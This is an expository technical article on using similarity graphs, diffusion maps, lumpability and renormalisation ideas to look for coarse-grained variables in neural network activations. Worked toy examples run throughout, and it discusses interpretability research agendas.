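# Finding coarse-grained variables in neural network activations with diffusion maps and similarity measures

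## Activations, checkpoints and similarity graphs

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units (or neurons), and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the previous layer's outputs. A large network has thousands of units per layer, so recording its activations produces very long lists of numbers. Some researchers search these lists for coarse-grained variables, which are a few numbers or labels, computed from the detailed state, that keep what matters for a stated purpose, as temperature does for the molecules of a gas. One tool for finding candidates is the diffusion map, which turns similarities between recordings into a random walk and uses the patterns that decay most slowly in that walk as coordinates.

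A toy network is enough to fix the vocabulary. It takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three units. The first unit outputs x₁, the second outputs x₂, and the third outputs x₁ − x₂, or zero if that difference is negative. A final layer multiplies the second unit's activation by 10, subtracts 5, and squashes the result into a probability of "yes". Three inputs, A = (2, 0), B = (2, 1) and C = (0, 2), produce these activations in the hidden layer:

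| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Input B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each row of the table is an activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer's units output for one input. The whole table is a snapshot, meaning the activation vectors of a set of inputs at one layer and one moment of training. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the same layout for real networks, with inputs as rows and units as columns.

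If a network spreads a concept over many units, only the whole row of activations carries it, so inspecting units one at a time can miss it. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, points out that some single units seem to encode a recognisable concept but many don't. A single layer is also a sensible place to look because, in a strictly feedforward network, one layer's vector fully determines everything the later layers compute.

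Training changes the weights, the multipliers that connect one layer's numbers to the next layer's units. Researchers usually save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Suppose that at an earlier checkpoint the toy network's third unit had no connection to x₂ and output x₁. Its column would then have been 2, 2, 0, and the vectors for A and B would have been (2, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 2), a distance of 1 apart. At the later checkpoint they are about 1.4 apart. Training has increased the distance between the two vectors, and we can measure this change from the activations alone.

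### Four kinds of point

All the methods below start from a collection of points and a rule for how similar any two of them are. The researcher chooses what counts as a point, and the same recordings allow at least four choices.

| Kind of point | In the toy network | What a coordinate over such points would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a row, such as (2, 1, 1) for B | how the network arranges its inputs |
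| Hidden unit | a column, such as (2, 1, 0) for unit 3 | which units respond to the same things |
| Checkpoint | the whole table at one moment of training | how training has moved the network |
| Whole network | one trained network among many | how separately trained networks differ |

It is easy to forget whether the points were photographs or neurons, but "the first coordinate of the network's activations" means something quite different in each case.

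The points in a similarity graph are most commonly inputs. *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (Reddy, 2026) studies snapshots from ResNet-18, an image classifier, with each image as one point. It uses labels such as "cat" or "truck" only after computing the similarities, so any grouping by class was already in the activations.

Each hidden unit is described by its column of activations. In the toy example, units 1 and 3 have similar columns, (2, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), while unit 2 has a very different one, (0, 1, 2). *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) compares units by their activations in a small network with three 64-unit layers, trained to read handwritten digits. It records the activations in a three-way array of epochs (passes through the training data) by units by inputs, and treats each unit at each epoch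 as a separate point. It uses activations rather than weights partly because units in different layers can have different numbers of weights, whereas every unit has an activation for every input.

One can turn a checkpoint into a point by writing its snapshot as a single list of numbers. The toy's early and late snapshots, nine numbers each, differ in one entry and are a distance of 1 apart. This doesn't work for separately trained networks, because the distance depends on the order of the units, which is arbitrary, as Klabunde and colleagues note. For example, swapping the toy's first two units and rewiring the final layer to match produces a network that behaves exactly as before, but its nine numbers are a distance of about 4.2 from the original nine.

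In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by placing each network in a "prediction space", using its output probabilities on a fixed set of images as its coordinates. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on a standard image collection and recorded each run at about 70 checkpoints. After they dropped the runs that failed numerically, 151,407 points remained, each representing one network at one checkpoint.

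### From similarities to a random walk

A similarity measure quantifies how alike two points are, and a distance quantifies how different they are. The familiar straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two points' entries. In the toy's later snapshot, the squared distances are 2 between A and B, 6 between B and C, and 12 between A and C.

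A kernel turns such distances into similarities and arranges them in a symmetric matrix with an entry for every pair of points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/4ε), where d is the distance. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they separate. The number ε is the bandwidth, and it sets how far apart two points may be and still count as similar. With ε = 1 the toy's similarities are 0.61 for A and B, 0.22 for B and C, and 0.05 for A and C. With ε = 0.1 even A and B drop below 0.01, so every point is practically alone. With ε = 100 all three pairs score at least 0.97 and the differences between them have almost vanished. (Conventions vary. Beier, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction with Diffusion Maps in Practice*, list ε, ε², 2ε² and 4ε as denominators in use, so bandwidths from different papers are not directly comparable.)

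The kernel matrix describes a weighted graph with a node for each point and a link between each pair, weighted by their similarity. Many methods keep only some of the links, such as those to a point's k nearest neighbours or those shorter than a fixed radius. This saves a lot of computation, but it can make the graph change abruptly, because a tiny shift in the activations can swap one neighbour for another, whereas Reddy proves that Gaussian similarities with a fixed bandwidth give step probabilities that change smoothly.

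The step probabilities come from dividing each row of the kernel matrix by its sum. The result is a Markov matrix, a matrix of step probabilities for a random walk in which each row adds up to 1. For the toy with ε = 1:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| from B | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| from C | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

(The last row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) A walker starting at A will probably stay there or step to B, and will rarely go straight to C.

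Suppose each point has a number, and we replace every number with the average of all three, weighted by the step probabilities in that point's row. This changes the shape of most patterns of numbers, but an eigenvector of the matrix keeps its shape and changes only in size. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the size changes. The toy example has three eigenvectors. The first has the same number on every point, so it doesn't distinguish them, and its eigenvalue is 1. The second is −0.50 on A, −0.24 on B and 1 on C, and it shrinks to 0.72 of its size at each step. The third mainly contrasts A with B and shrinks to 0.21 of its size.

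So the difference between C and the other two inputs lasts longer than the difference between A and B. A diffusion map uses these differences in fading speed. Patterns that fade slowly mark the large-scale divisions among the points, while those that fade fast mark the details. With three points, the division is easy to see in the original table. The eigenvectors are worth computing when the table is too large to read this way, as with 50,000 images and a few thousand units.

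### Straight lines and curved data

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older, simpler method that is usually tried first for shortening long lists of numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the original measurements that varies most across the data, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The weights for each component form an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of measurements varies together. Each eigenvalue is the variance of its component.

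*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) gives an example with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component carries 78.8% of the variance and measures overall size. The second carries 16.7% and measures an aspect of shape by contrasting length with height and width. Two numbers per tooth therefore capture 95.5% of the variance in the nine measurements. PCA applied to a snapshot would likewise describe each input by a few weighted sums of its activations.

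PCA takes little compute and has no bandwidth to set, but it still requires a choice about how to scale the measurements. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that the components change if the units of one measurement change, for instance from centimetres to millimetres. Rescaling every measurement to the same spread removes that dependence, but generally yields different components from those of the unscaled data.

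The more serious limitation is that PCA works with straight lines. On a spiral whose distance from the centre equals the angle it has turned through, in radians, the points reached after one full turn and after two are about 6.3 apart in a straight line but about 60 apart along the curve. Extending the spiral sideways into a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions gives the "Swiss roll", the standard test for methods of this sort. Two coordinates locate any point on the sheet (how far along the roll, how far across it), but no flat projection recovers both coordinates. An end-on view shows a spiral, which keeps the turns apart but loses the position across the sheet and leaves the length coiled up. In a side view, the turns lie on top of one another.

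*A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) shows the same failure on 698 images of a face. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, or a list of 4,096 brightness values, but the images vary only in left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting direction. PCA overestimated the number of dimensions. The paper's method, Isomap, uses straight-line distance only between near neighbours and measures longer distances by adding up short hops between neighbours. It found three coordinates, which correlated with the three true factors at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92.

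The Swiss roll and the face images are examples of data manifolds. A manifold is a shape that looks flat close up, as the earth does to someone standing on it, and its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small region of it. *Unsupervised Metric Learning in Presence of Missing Data* (2018) describes the Swiss roll as two-dimensional because it looks like a plane near any point. Meila and Zhang's *Manifold learning* (2023) defines manifold learning as the set of methods for finding such low-dimensional structure. Diffusion maps are one of these methods.

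The idea that real data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold is a hypothesis, and it can be false. The Isomap paper describes one of its own data sets, of handwritten 2s, as having no clear manifold geometry. The same may be true of a layer's activations.

Even when the data lie on a manifold, we have to choose how close two points must be to count as near. On the spiral, a Gaussian kernel with ε = 1 gives the two marked points a similarity of about 0.00005, so a random walk between them has to follow the curve. With ε = 40 the similarity is 0.78, and the walk can jump straight across the gap, so its slow patterns no longer follow the curve.

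### Which coordinates, and by whose measure?

The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* describes interpreting trained networks as essentially a search for the right macro-variables, and proposes finding them by building a random walk from a kernel and examining its slow patterns. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) examines whether a few large-scale variables could predict how a network with billions of weights will change during training. It derives an exact five-variable model for one special case.

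Any search for coarse-grained variables needs assumptions. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, object that PCA and sparse autoencoders both rely on strong assumptions about structure. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Diffusion maps don't assume linearity, but they depend a good deal on the similarity measure.

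In the toy network, the way inputs group together depends on the similarity measure. Input B is closer to A under activation-based similarity, which compares activation vectors, because its squared distance is 2 to A and 6 to C. B is closer to C under behavioural similarity, which compares what the network does, because the network answers "yes" with probability 0.01 for A, 0.99 for B and practically 1 for C. Both groupings are correct. A random walk built on activation-based similarity has a slow pattern that sets C apart, while one built on behavioural similarity has a slow pattern that sets A apart. The question is therefore which few coordinates describe a network's activations, and how much the answer depends on the similarity measure chosen beforehand.

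## What makes a coarse-grained variable a good one

Different similarity measures group the toy network's three inputs differently, and nothing about the groups themselves favours one grouping over the other. To choose between them, we have to decide what a coarse-grained variable should preserve.

A coarse-grained variable is a function that maps each detailed state, or micro-state, to a member of a smaller set. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) calls this function π and requires only that it is many-to-one and leaves no member of the smaller set unused. Every such variable sorts the micro-states into non-overlapping groups, with all the micro-states that share a value in the same group.

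This requirement is very weak, because there are 115,975 ways to sort just ten micro-states into groups, and most of them are useless. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) illustrate the problem in *Computational Mechanics* with a fictional encyclopaedia from Jorge Luis Borges, which divides animals into those belonging to the Emperor, stray dogs, those that have just broken a flower vase, and so on. They object that we learn nothing about animals from the scheme.

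It helps to keep four tests apart:

| Test | A variable passes if | Methods that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | similar micro-states get similar values and dissimilar ones stay apart | PCA, Isomap, diffusion maps |
| Slowness | its value changes much more slowly than the details do | diffusion maps |
| Closure | its present value predicts its future values as well as the details would | lumping, causal states |
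| Influence | changing its value changes what the system does | experiments that alter activations |

### Passing one test and failing another

In the toy network, the final layer uses only unit 2, so that unit completely determines the network's answer. The squared distances between the three activation vectors add up to 20 (2 + 6 + 12), and unit 2 accounts for only 6 of that. Units 1 and 3 account for the other 14, so a variable made of their activations preserves most of the geometry, but we could overwrite both activations with any numbers without changing the answer.

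A variable can be closed without being slow. Suppose a machine has two independent switches, one that flips with probability 0.01 at each step and another that flips with probability 0.4. The position of the fast switch is a closed variable because its chance of flipping is 0.4 regardless of the slow switch's position. A method that keeps only the slowest pattern will discard it, which is the wrong choice if the fast switch controls the lamp and the slow one controls nothing.

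A variable can change slowly and predict its own future well without influencing the network's output. For example, a hidden unit whose activations stay constant throughout training is perfectly predictable, but it has no effect if the next layer multiplies those activations by zero.

A coordinate can also be "slow" in two easily confused senses: in the diffusion map's random walk, or over the course of training. When the points are inputs, such as photographs, the walk moves from one input to another, which the network never does. *Fruit of Preterition* describes the step from a static kernel to a random walk as a modelling choice rather than a dynamics that the network already has. A slow coordinate in this walk separates inputs that are hard to reach from one another, but it may change quickly or slowly during training. Finding out which requires looking at several checkpoints.

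### Closure and lumpability

Suppose φ is the rule that takes a micro-state x to the next one. The variable π is closed if there is some rule ψ, working on the coarse values alone, for which

π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every x.

With a good coarse-grained variable, updating the detailed state and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then updating the summary. Atay and colleagues measure any departure from this as the largest difference between the two results over the states of interest.

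For a random walk, the corresponding condition is lumpability. Atay and colleagues restate Kemeny and Snell's standard theorem that, when the states of a Markov chain are sorted into groups, the groups form a Markov chain of their own if and only if, for every pair of groups G and H, all the states in G have the same total probability of moving into H at the next step. The states in G may differ in how they divide that probability among the members of H.

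Here is a chain that fails:

| | to A1 | to A2 | to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| from A2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| from B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

We would like to merge A1 and A2 into a single state A. But the walker moves to B with probability 0.1 from A1 and 0.5 from A2, so knowing that it is in A doesn't fix its chance of reaching B. A walker that has just arrived from B is equally likely to be in A1 or A2, and its chance of returning to B on the next step is 0.30. If it stays in A for one step, it is more likely to be in A1, and the chance drops to 0.24. After another step in A the chance is 0.19, and it keeps falling towards 0.10. If we observe only whether the walker is in A or B, the process has memory, because how long the walker has been in A helps predict when it will leave.

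We can also put a number on what the merger loses. For a walker that has just entered A, the next step carries 0.88 bits of uncertainty if we know only "A", and 0.73 bits on average if we know whether it is in A1 or A2. The difference is about 0.15 bits. Atay and colleagues call a variable informationally closed when this difference is zero, and prove that informational closure guarantees a coarse process without memory. (The converse doesn't hold.)

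The theorem covers what *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls strong lumpability, where the groups form a Markov chain from any starting distribution. Under weak lumpability, they may form one only from certain starting distributions.

*A robust spectral method for finding lumpings and meta stable states* (Jacobi, 2008) gives a three-state chain in which states 1 and 2 can be merged. From state 1, the walker stays with probability 3/4 and moves to state 3 with probability 1/4. From state 2, it moves to state 1 with probability 1/4, stays with probability 1/2 and moves to state 3 with probability 1/4. From state 3, it stays or moves to state 2, each with probability 1/2. States 1 and 2 have different transition probabilities, but the walker moves from either one to state 3 with probability 1/4, so the merged state has the same probability of moving to state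 3 whichever of the two the walker is in.

The merger of states 1 and 2 is visible in the eigenvector (−1, −1, 2), which has equal entries on those states. Jacobi explains that a chain can be lumped into K groups exactly when K of its eigenvectors, including the all-equal one, are constant within every group. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) recommends searching by eigenvector because the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of states.

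Keeping only the slowest non-constant eigenvector can miss a closed grouping. In Jacobi's chain, the pattern that reveals the grouping, (−1, −1, 2), shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. The slowest non-constant pattern, (1, 0, −1), shrinks only to a half, but it has a different value on every state and so doesn't show the grouping. Jacobi's chain isn't reversible, meaning that in the long run the walker doesn't make every move as often as its reverse. A diffusion map always builds a reversible chain, but the same problem occurs with the two switches, which form a reversible chain.

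Slowness is evidence of closure when mixing inside each group is fast compared with movement between groups, which can be checked. If we divide the two probabilities of leaving A in the failing chain by 100, A1 moves to B with probability 0.001 and A2 with 0.005. The walker then spends hundreds of steps in A, so "A or B" is a slow variable. If the walker can't pass between A1 and A2, the variable is no more closed than before. If it moves freely between them, its chance of leaving soon stops depending on where it entered and settles at about 0.003. Jacobi describes groups of this second kind as metastable states and treats them as an approximate lumping.

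Symmetry also produces lumpings, and the lumped variables need not change slowly. Atay and colleagues use it for simulations of many interacting agents, where swapping identical agents leaves the step probabilities unchanged. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) uses the symmetries of a graph in a similar way. Neural networks have this kind of symmetry because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. Ordinary gradient descent updates a reordered network the same way as the original, so we can ignore the order of the units during training without losing anything.

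Methods for finding groups don't necessarily optimize for closure. *State aggregations in Markov chains and block models of networks* (2020) constructs lumpable chains and reports that most of the algorithms tested on one such system returned the assortative grouping, which has dense links inside each group. Such groups are also the easiest to see in a similarity graph.

Closure isn't enough by itself either. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, point out that if every micro-state is in one group, we can predict with complete accuracy that the system will still be in that group tomorrow. They instead start with the quantities somebody wants to predict, and split the groups only as far as needed to make the process memoryless. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature need no further splitting. The choice of quantities depends on the observer's interests,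 but the system's dynamics then determine the coarsest grouping that works.

### Merging by predicted future

Computational mechanics, the theory that Shalizi and Crutchfield set out, builds this grouping from sequences of observations. Two histories belong together if they give the same probability to every possible future:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

The resulting groups are called causal states. How much the histories resemble each other plays no part in the definition.

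In one simple example, a source emits a 0 after every 1, and emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability after every 0. The histories 000000 and 101010 differ in three of their six places, but they belong to the same causal state because both end in 0 and so give the same probabilities for all future symbols. Although 000000 and 000001 differ only in the last place, they belong to different causal states, since the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the first history and is certain to be 0 after the second. A kernel that compared histories place by place would wrongly treat this second pair as more similar than the first. The source can produce 21 different histories of six symbols, which fall into only two causal states, "ends in 0" and "ends in 1".

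Two histories can have the same next symbol and still be in different causal states. In the endlessly repeating sequence 001001001…, a history ending in 1 and a history ending in 10 are both followed by 0, but the next two symbols are 00 after the first and 01 after the second. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe constructing the states by repeated refinement, where we group histories by the distribution of the next symbol, then split those groups using the next two symbols, and so on without limit.

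Causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that predicts the future as well as the complete history does. Shalizi and Moore describe any other grouping with equal predictive power as a subdivision of the causal states, ignoring histories with zero probability. A process's statistical complexity is the information needed to specify its causal state, which is 0.92 bits for the coin-toss source. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the same theory to rows of spins, the tiny up-or-down magnets of statistical physics.

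A causal state can pass the closure test and still have no causal influence. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory only in an extremely weak sense, close to David Hume's, in which one type of event regularly follows another. For example, a causal state built from weather records would distinguish high barometer readings from low ones because they help to predict a storm, but pushing the needle doesn't bring rain.

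*Fruit of Preterition* treats merging by similarity and merging by predicted future as two separate ways to coarse-grain a network, and proposes using related kernels for both. A symmetric kernel always gives a reversible walk, but a map from pasts to futures generally runs in only one direction, so merging by predicted future needs a clustering method that doesn't assume reversibility. The post contains no experiments. The usual diffusion map merges by similarity, so any claim that its groups predict what a network will do next needs separate evidence.

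### What renormalisation does in physics

Physicists have a well-developed method for discarding detail, called renormalisation. *Renormalization Roadmap*, Lauren's post from the AI safety organisation PIBBSS, gives the example of a bridge, which engineers can design safely without considering quantum effects. Renormalisation produces a separate, simplified theory for each scale and shows how the theory's parameters change from one scale to the next.

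A row of spins is simple enough to work through. Let K be the strength with which each spin pulls its neighbours into line with itself, relative to the temperature. Now remove every second spin by averaging over its two possible directions. The remaining spins behave exactly like another row of the same kind, with a new strength K′ given by

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

We then rescale, treating the surviving spins as nearest neighbours, and repeat. The coupling strength K falls from 1 to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. It vanishes as we zoom out, so distant spins are practically independent. Physicists call a parameter irrelevant if it shrinks under this procedure, relevant if it grows, and marginal if it barely changes.

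The row of spins is unusually simple because one number describes the interactions at every stage. On a two-dimensional grid, removing spins creates new interactions between spins that are further apart, which adds parameters. One can drop the new parameters by hand, but the simplified theory then no longer reproduces the measurable quantities exactly (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*). *Fruit of Preterition* interprets this sort of truncation as assuming closure, meaning that the few retained parameters determine their own values at the next scale.

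In these spin models, as Jacobi observes, renormalisation aims to preserve the statistics of the system at equilibrium, whereas lumping preserves how the system moves from state to state.

### The scale-aware interpretability agenda

Greenspan and colleagues want to apply this thinking to neural networks. Their agenda, published in February 2026, aims to find the natural scales at which a network organises information, work out which features matter at each scale, and provide guarantees, or at least diagnostics, for when one can ignore fine detail. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense.

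The final and most demanding aim is a form of the influence test. Greenspan and colleagues want to be able to prove that, given the coarse description, no disturbance confined to the discarded directions can change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Sparse autoencoders, for example, provide no limit on how much the discarded part of an activation vector can affect behaviour. If rare but dangerous behaviour depends on that part, a description that is accurate on average will miss that behaviour.

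Networks don't come with the notion of distance that physical systems have, which makes it harder to decide what to merge. Spins that are close together in space interact strongly, so it makes sense to merge neighbours. In a network, "nearby" could refer to neighbouring pixels, neighbouring words or activation vectors that are similar under a kernel. Greenspan and colleagues accept that the right scale must largely be found empirically, and warn that a badly chosen one could produce a cryptic description. They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

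*Fruit of Preterition* offers a concrete version of all three aims. It uses the slowest eigenvalues of a random walk to set the natural scale, treats the slow patterns as the relevant ones, and takes a gap between slow and fast eigenvalues as a sign that fine detail is safe to drop. The first two proposals are reasonable, but a gap doesn't show that the detail is safe to drop. It shows that some patterns in the walk fade much more slowly than others, and the machine with two switches has a clean gap even though its fast switch controls the lamp. To show that the discarded patterns don't matter, researchers have to disturb them and measure what the network does.

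The agenda proposes a toy model for studying coarse-graining and a general tool for extracting structure at several scales from real networks, but leaves both for future work.

Researchers disagree even about which end of a network is the coarse one. *Renormalization Roadmap*, the earlier post, treats a network's starting representation as coarse and the later, optimised one as finer, because the network adds structure that helps it cope with unseen data. Brill, who later became a co-author of the agenda, objected in the comments that this seemed backwards, because a network compresses a detailed input into a coarse output such as a label, and discarding irrelevant detail allows it to generalise. The authors replied that the direction depends on how the scale is defined. During training, they said, a network starts with a simple description and gains finer structure. They agreed that passing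 an input through the layers can be seen as coarse-graining, but added that each layer can also be seen as refining the features before it.

In a strictly feedforward network, two inputs with identical activation vectors at one layer will have identical vectors at every later layer. In that sense, Brill is right that the grouping can only become coarser. But the distances between different vectors can grow or shrink from one layer to the next. The toy network's final layer enlarges the small difference between A and B and almost erases the bigger one between B and C.

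## How a diffusion map computes coordinates

The number of steps in the random walk sets the scale at which a diffusion map describes the data. After a few steps, a walker has reached only nearby points, so small groups of points are still distinct. After many steps, only the largest divisions remain. *Diffusion maps* (Coifman and Lafon, 2006) shows this with 900 points in a plane that form three clusters. After 8 steps, the transition probabilities form three separate blocks. After 64 steps, the two closest clusters have merged, and after 1,024 steps, the walker's position hardly depends on where it started.

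Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the similarity k(i, j) of every pair of points, usually with a Gaussian kernel.
2. Add up each point's similarities to get q(i), an estimate of how crowded its surroundings are, and divide each k(i, j) by (q(i) q(j))^α. The exponent α, usually between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to correct for crowding.
3. Divide each row by its sum, which gives the Markov matrix P.
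4. Find the eigenvectors of P and sort them by eigenvalue. Discard the constant one, whose eigenvalue is 1, and call the rest ψ₁, ψ₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …
5. Choose a number of steps t, and give point i the coordinates λ₁ᵗψ₁(i), λ₂ᵗψ₂(i), and so on.

In the first step, the researcher decides what makes two points alike. The remaining steps are arithmetic on the kernel matrix, although the researcher must still choose α and t.

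### Four points in two pairs

Take four points that form two pairs. Each point has similarity 1 to itself, 0.8 to its partner and 0.05 to each point in the other pair. Every row of the kernel matrix then adds up to 1.9. Since all four points are equally crowded, the density correction rescales every entry by the same factor, and α makes no difference. Dividing by the row sums gives these step probabilities:

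| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 0.526 | 0.421 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| from 2 | 0.421 | 0.526 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| from 3 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.526 | 0.421 |
| from 4 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.421 | 0.526 |

The matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern on points 1 to 4 | What it contrasts | Eigenvalue | Timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing | 1 | never fades |
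| (1, 1, −1, −1) | one pair with the other | 0.895 | 9.0 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | the members of the first pair | 0.105 | 0.44 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | the members of the second pair | 0.105 | 0.44 |

We can check the second row by hand. Averaging the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) using the probabilities for point 1 as weights gives 0.526 + 0.421 − 0.026 − 0.026, or about 0.895, which is the eigenvalue. The timescale is −1/ln λ, the number of steps a pattern takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. The difference between the pairs lasts about twenty times as long as the differences within each pair.

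The drop from 0.895 to 0.105 is a spectral gap, and here it corresponds to an exact simplification of the chain, in which each pair of points becomes one state. From any point, the walker stays in the same pair with probability 0.526 + 0.421 = 0.947 and crosses to the other with probability 0.053. Because the crossing probability is the same for both points in a pair, the pairs meet the condition for lumpability and form a two-state chain. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.895, the same as those of the two slowest patterns in the original chain, so merging the points removes only the two fast patterns.

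The lumping is exact only because all four similarities between the pairs are equal. If point 1 were slightly closer to the other pair than point 2 is, the gap would remain, but the two-state chain would be only an approximation.

Many data sets have no such gap. Coifman and Lafon note that the eigenvalues decline smoothly when points cover a continuous shape evenly, without clusters. They therefore set a threshold δ and discard a coordinate once its λᵗ falls below δ times λ₁ᵗ. With δ = 0.1, the four-point example keeps all three coordinates at t = 1, because 0.105 is 12% of 0.895. At t = 2 the ratio falls to 1.4%, so only the slow coordinate remains.

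### Diffusion distance

The coordinates come with an exact guarantee about distances. Let Pᵗ(i, k) be the probability that a walker starting at i is at k after t steps, and let π(k) be the share of its time that the walker spends at k in the long run. The diffusion distance between i and j is given by

D_t(i, j)² = Σₖ [Pᵗ(i, k) − Pᵗ(j, k)]² / π(k).

Two points are close if walkers that start from them end up in the same places with similar probabilities. In the example, π is 1/4 everywhere. At t = 1 the diffusion distance is 0.30 between partners and 1.80 between points in different pairs, a ratio of 6. At t = 2 the ratio is 51. If the similarities came from a Gaussian kernel, the corresponding ratio of straight-line distances would be 3.7.

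The diffusion distance depends on every path of length t between two points. Coifman and Lafon argue that this makes it much more robust to noise than the shortest path, which Isomap uses. For example, one stray point between two turns of a spiral can create a shortcut that the shortest path will follow but a random walk will usually miss.

Straight-line distance between diffusion coordinates equals diffusion distance. To see why, write the t-step probabilities in terms of the eigenvectors:

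Pᵗ(i, k) = Σₗ λₗᵗ ψₗ(i) ψₗ(k) π(k).

Put this into the definition of D_t and add up over k. The products of different eigenvectors cancel, because Σₖ π(k) ψₗ(k) ψₘ(k) is zero when l and m differ, and what remains is

D_t(i, j)² = Σₗ λₗ²ᵗ [ψₗ(i) − ψₗ(j)]².

The constant eigenvector contributes nothing to the distance between points. For points 1 and 3 at t = 1, the slow pattern contributes 3.20 to the squared distance and the fast patterns contribute a total of 0.04, so keeping only the slow coordinate changes the distance from 1.80 to 1.79.

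The result depends on scaling each eigenvector so that Σₖ π(k) ψₗ(k)² = 1. García-Heredia, Alaíz and Fernández (2025), in *Deep Diffusion Maps*, point out that the eigenvectors of P can't be used at whatever length the software returns. They instead take the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues as P and divide the kth entry of each by √π(k).

### What the density correction changes

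Suppose a data set contains two photographs with similarity 0.01. A walker at the second photograph moves to the first with probability 0.0099. If the data set also contains nine near-identical copies of the first photograph, the walker's chance of moving to the first photograph or one of its copies rises to 0.091 without a correction (α = 0), even though the two original photographs are no more alike. With α = 1, the chance is 0.011, almost the same as without the copies.

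Coifman and Lafon prove a general version of this for points on a smooth shape. As the number of points grows and the bandwidth shrinks, the walk approaches a continuous diffusion in which a pattern f changes at a rate proportional to

∇²f + 2(1 − α) ∇log q · ∇f,

where q is now the density of the points. The first term describes even spreading. The second is a drift towards crowded regions, which is strongest at α = 0 and vanishes at α = 1. So α = 0 recovers a mixture of the shape and the way somebody sampled it, while α = 1 recovers the shape alone. (Mathematicians call the operator that remains at α = 1 the Laplace–Beltrami operator.) When Coifman and Lafon applied both to unevenly sampled closed curves, α = 1 laid the points out on a perfect circle and α = 0 tended to produce corners where the points were dense.

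Removing the effect of density isn't always an improvement. García-Heredia and colleagues removed it (α = 1) for artificial surfaces but kept it (α = 0) for handwritten digits and speech sounds, because the density of real data may be informative. For a network's activations, the choice of α determines whether a type of input has more influence on the coordinates when the data set contains more examples of it.

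Chemists often use α = ½ because it connects the walk to physical motion. If the points are states of a molecule at equilibrium, dense regions have low energy. The walk then approximates the motion of a particle that drifts downhill in energy while receiving random kicks, as Gökdemir and Rydzewski explain in *Machine Learning of Slow Collective Variables and Enhanced Sampling via Spatial Techniques*. A few eigenvalues close to 1, followed by a gap, then indicate long-lived states with rare transitions between them. But this construction doesn't use physical time, and the inference holds only if the molecule moves in roughly this way. For photographs given to a classifier, a timescale of nine steps describes only the similarity graph.

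### Choosing the bandwidth

The example took its similarities as given, but with a Gaussian kernel they depend on the bandwidth ε. Halving ε squares every similarity, and doubling it takes the square root. The effect on the four points is large:

| Bandwidth | Similarity within a pair | Similarity across pairs | Slow eigenvalue | Slow timescale | Fast timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 0.994 | 164 | 0.66 |
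| original | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.895 | 9.0 | 0.44 |
| double | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.618 | 2.1 | 0.32 |

The slow pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1) in all three cases, but its timescale ranges from 2 to 164 steps. The pattern is therefore much better evidence than the timescale, and comparing timescales from maps with different bandwidths makes little sense.

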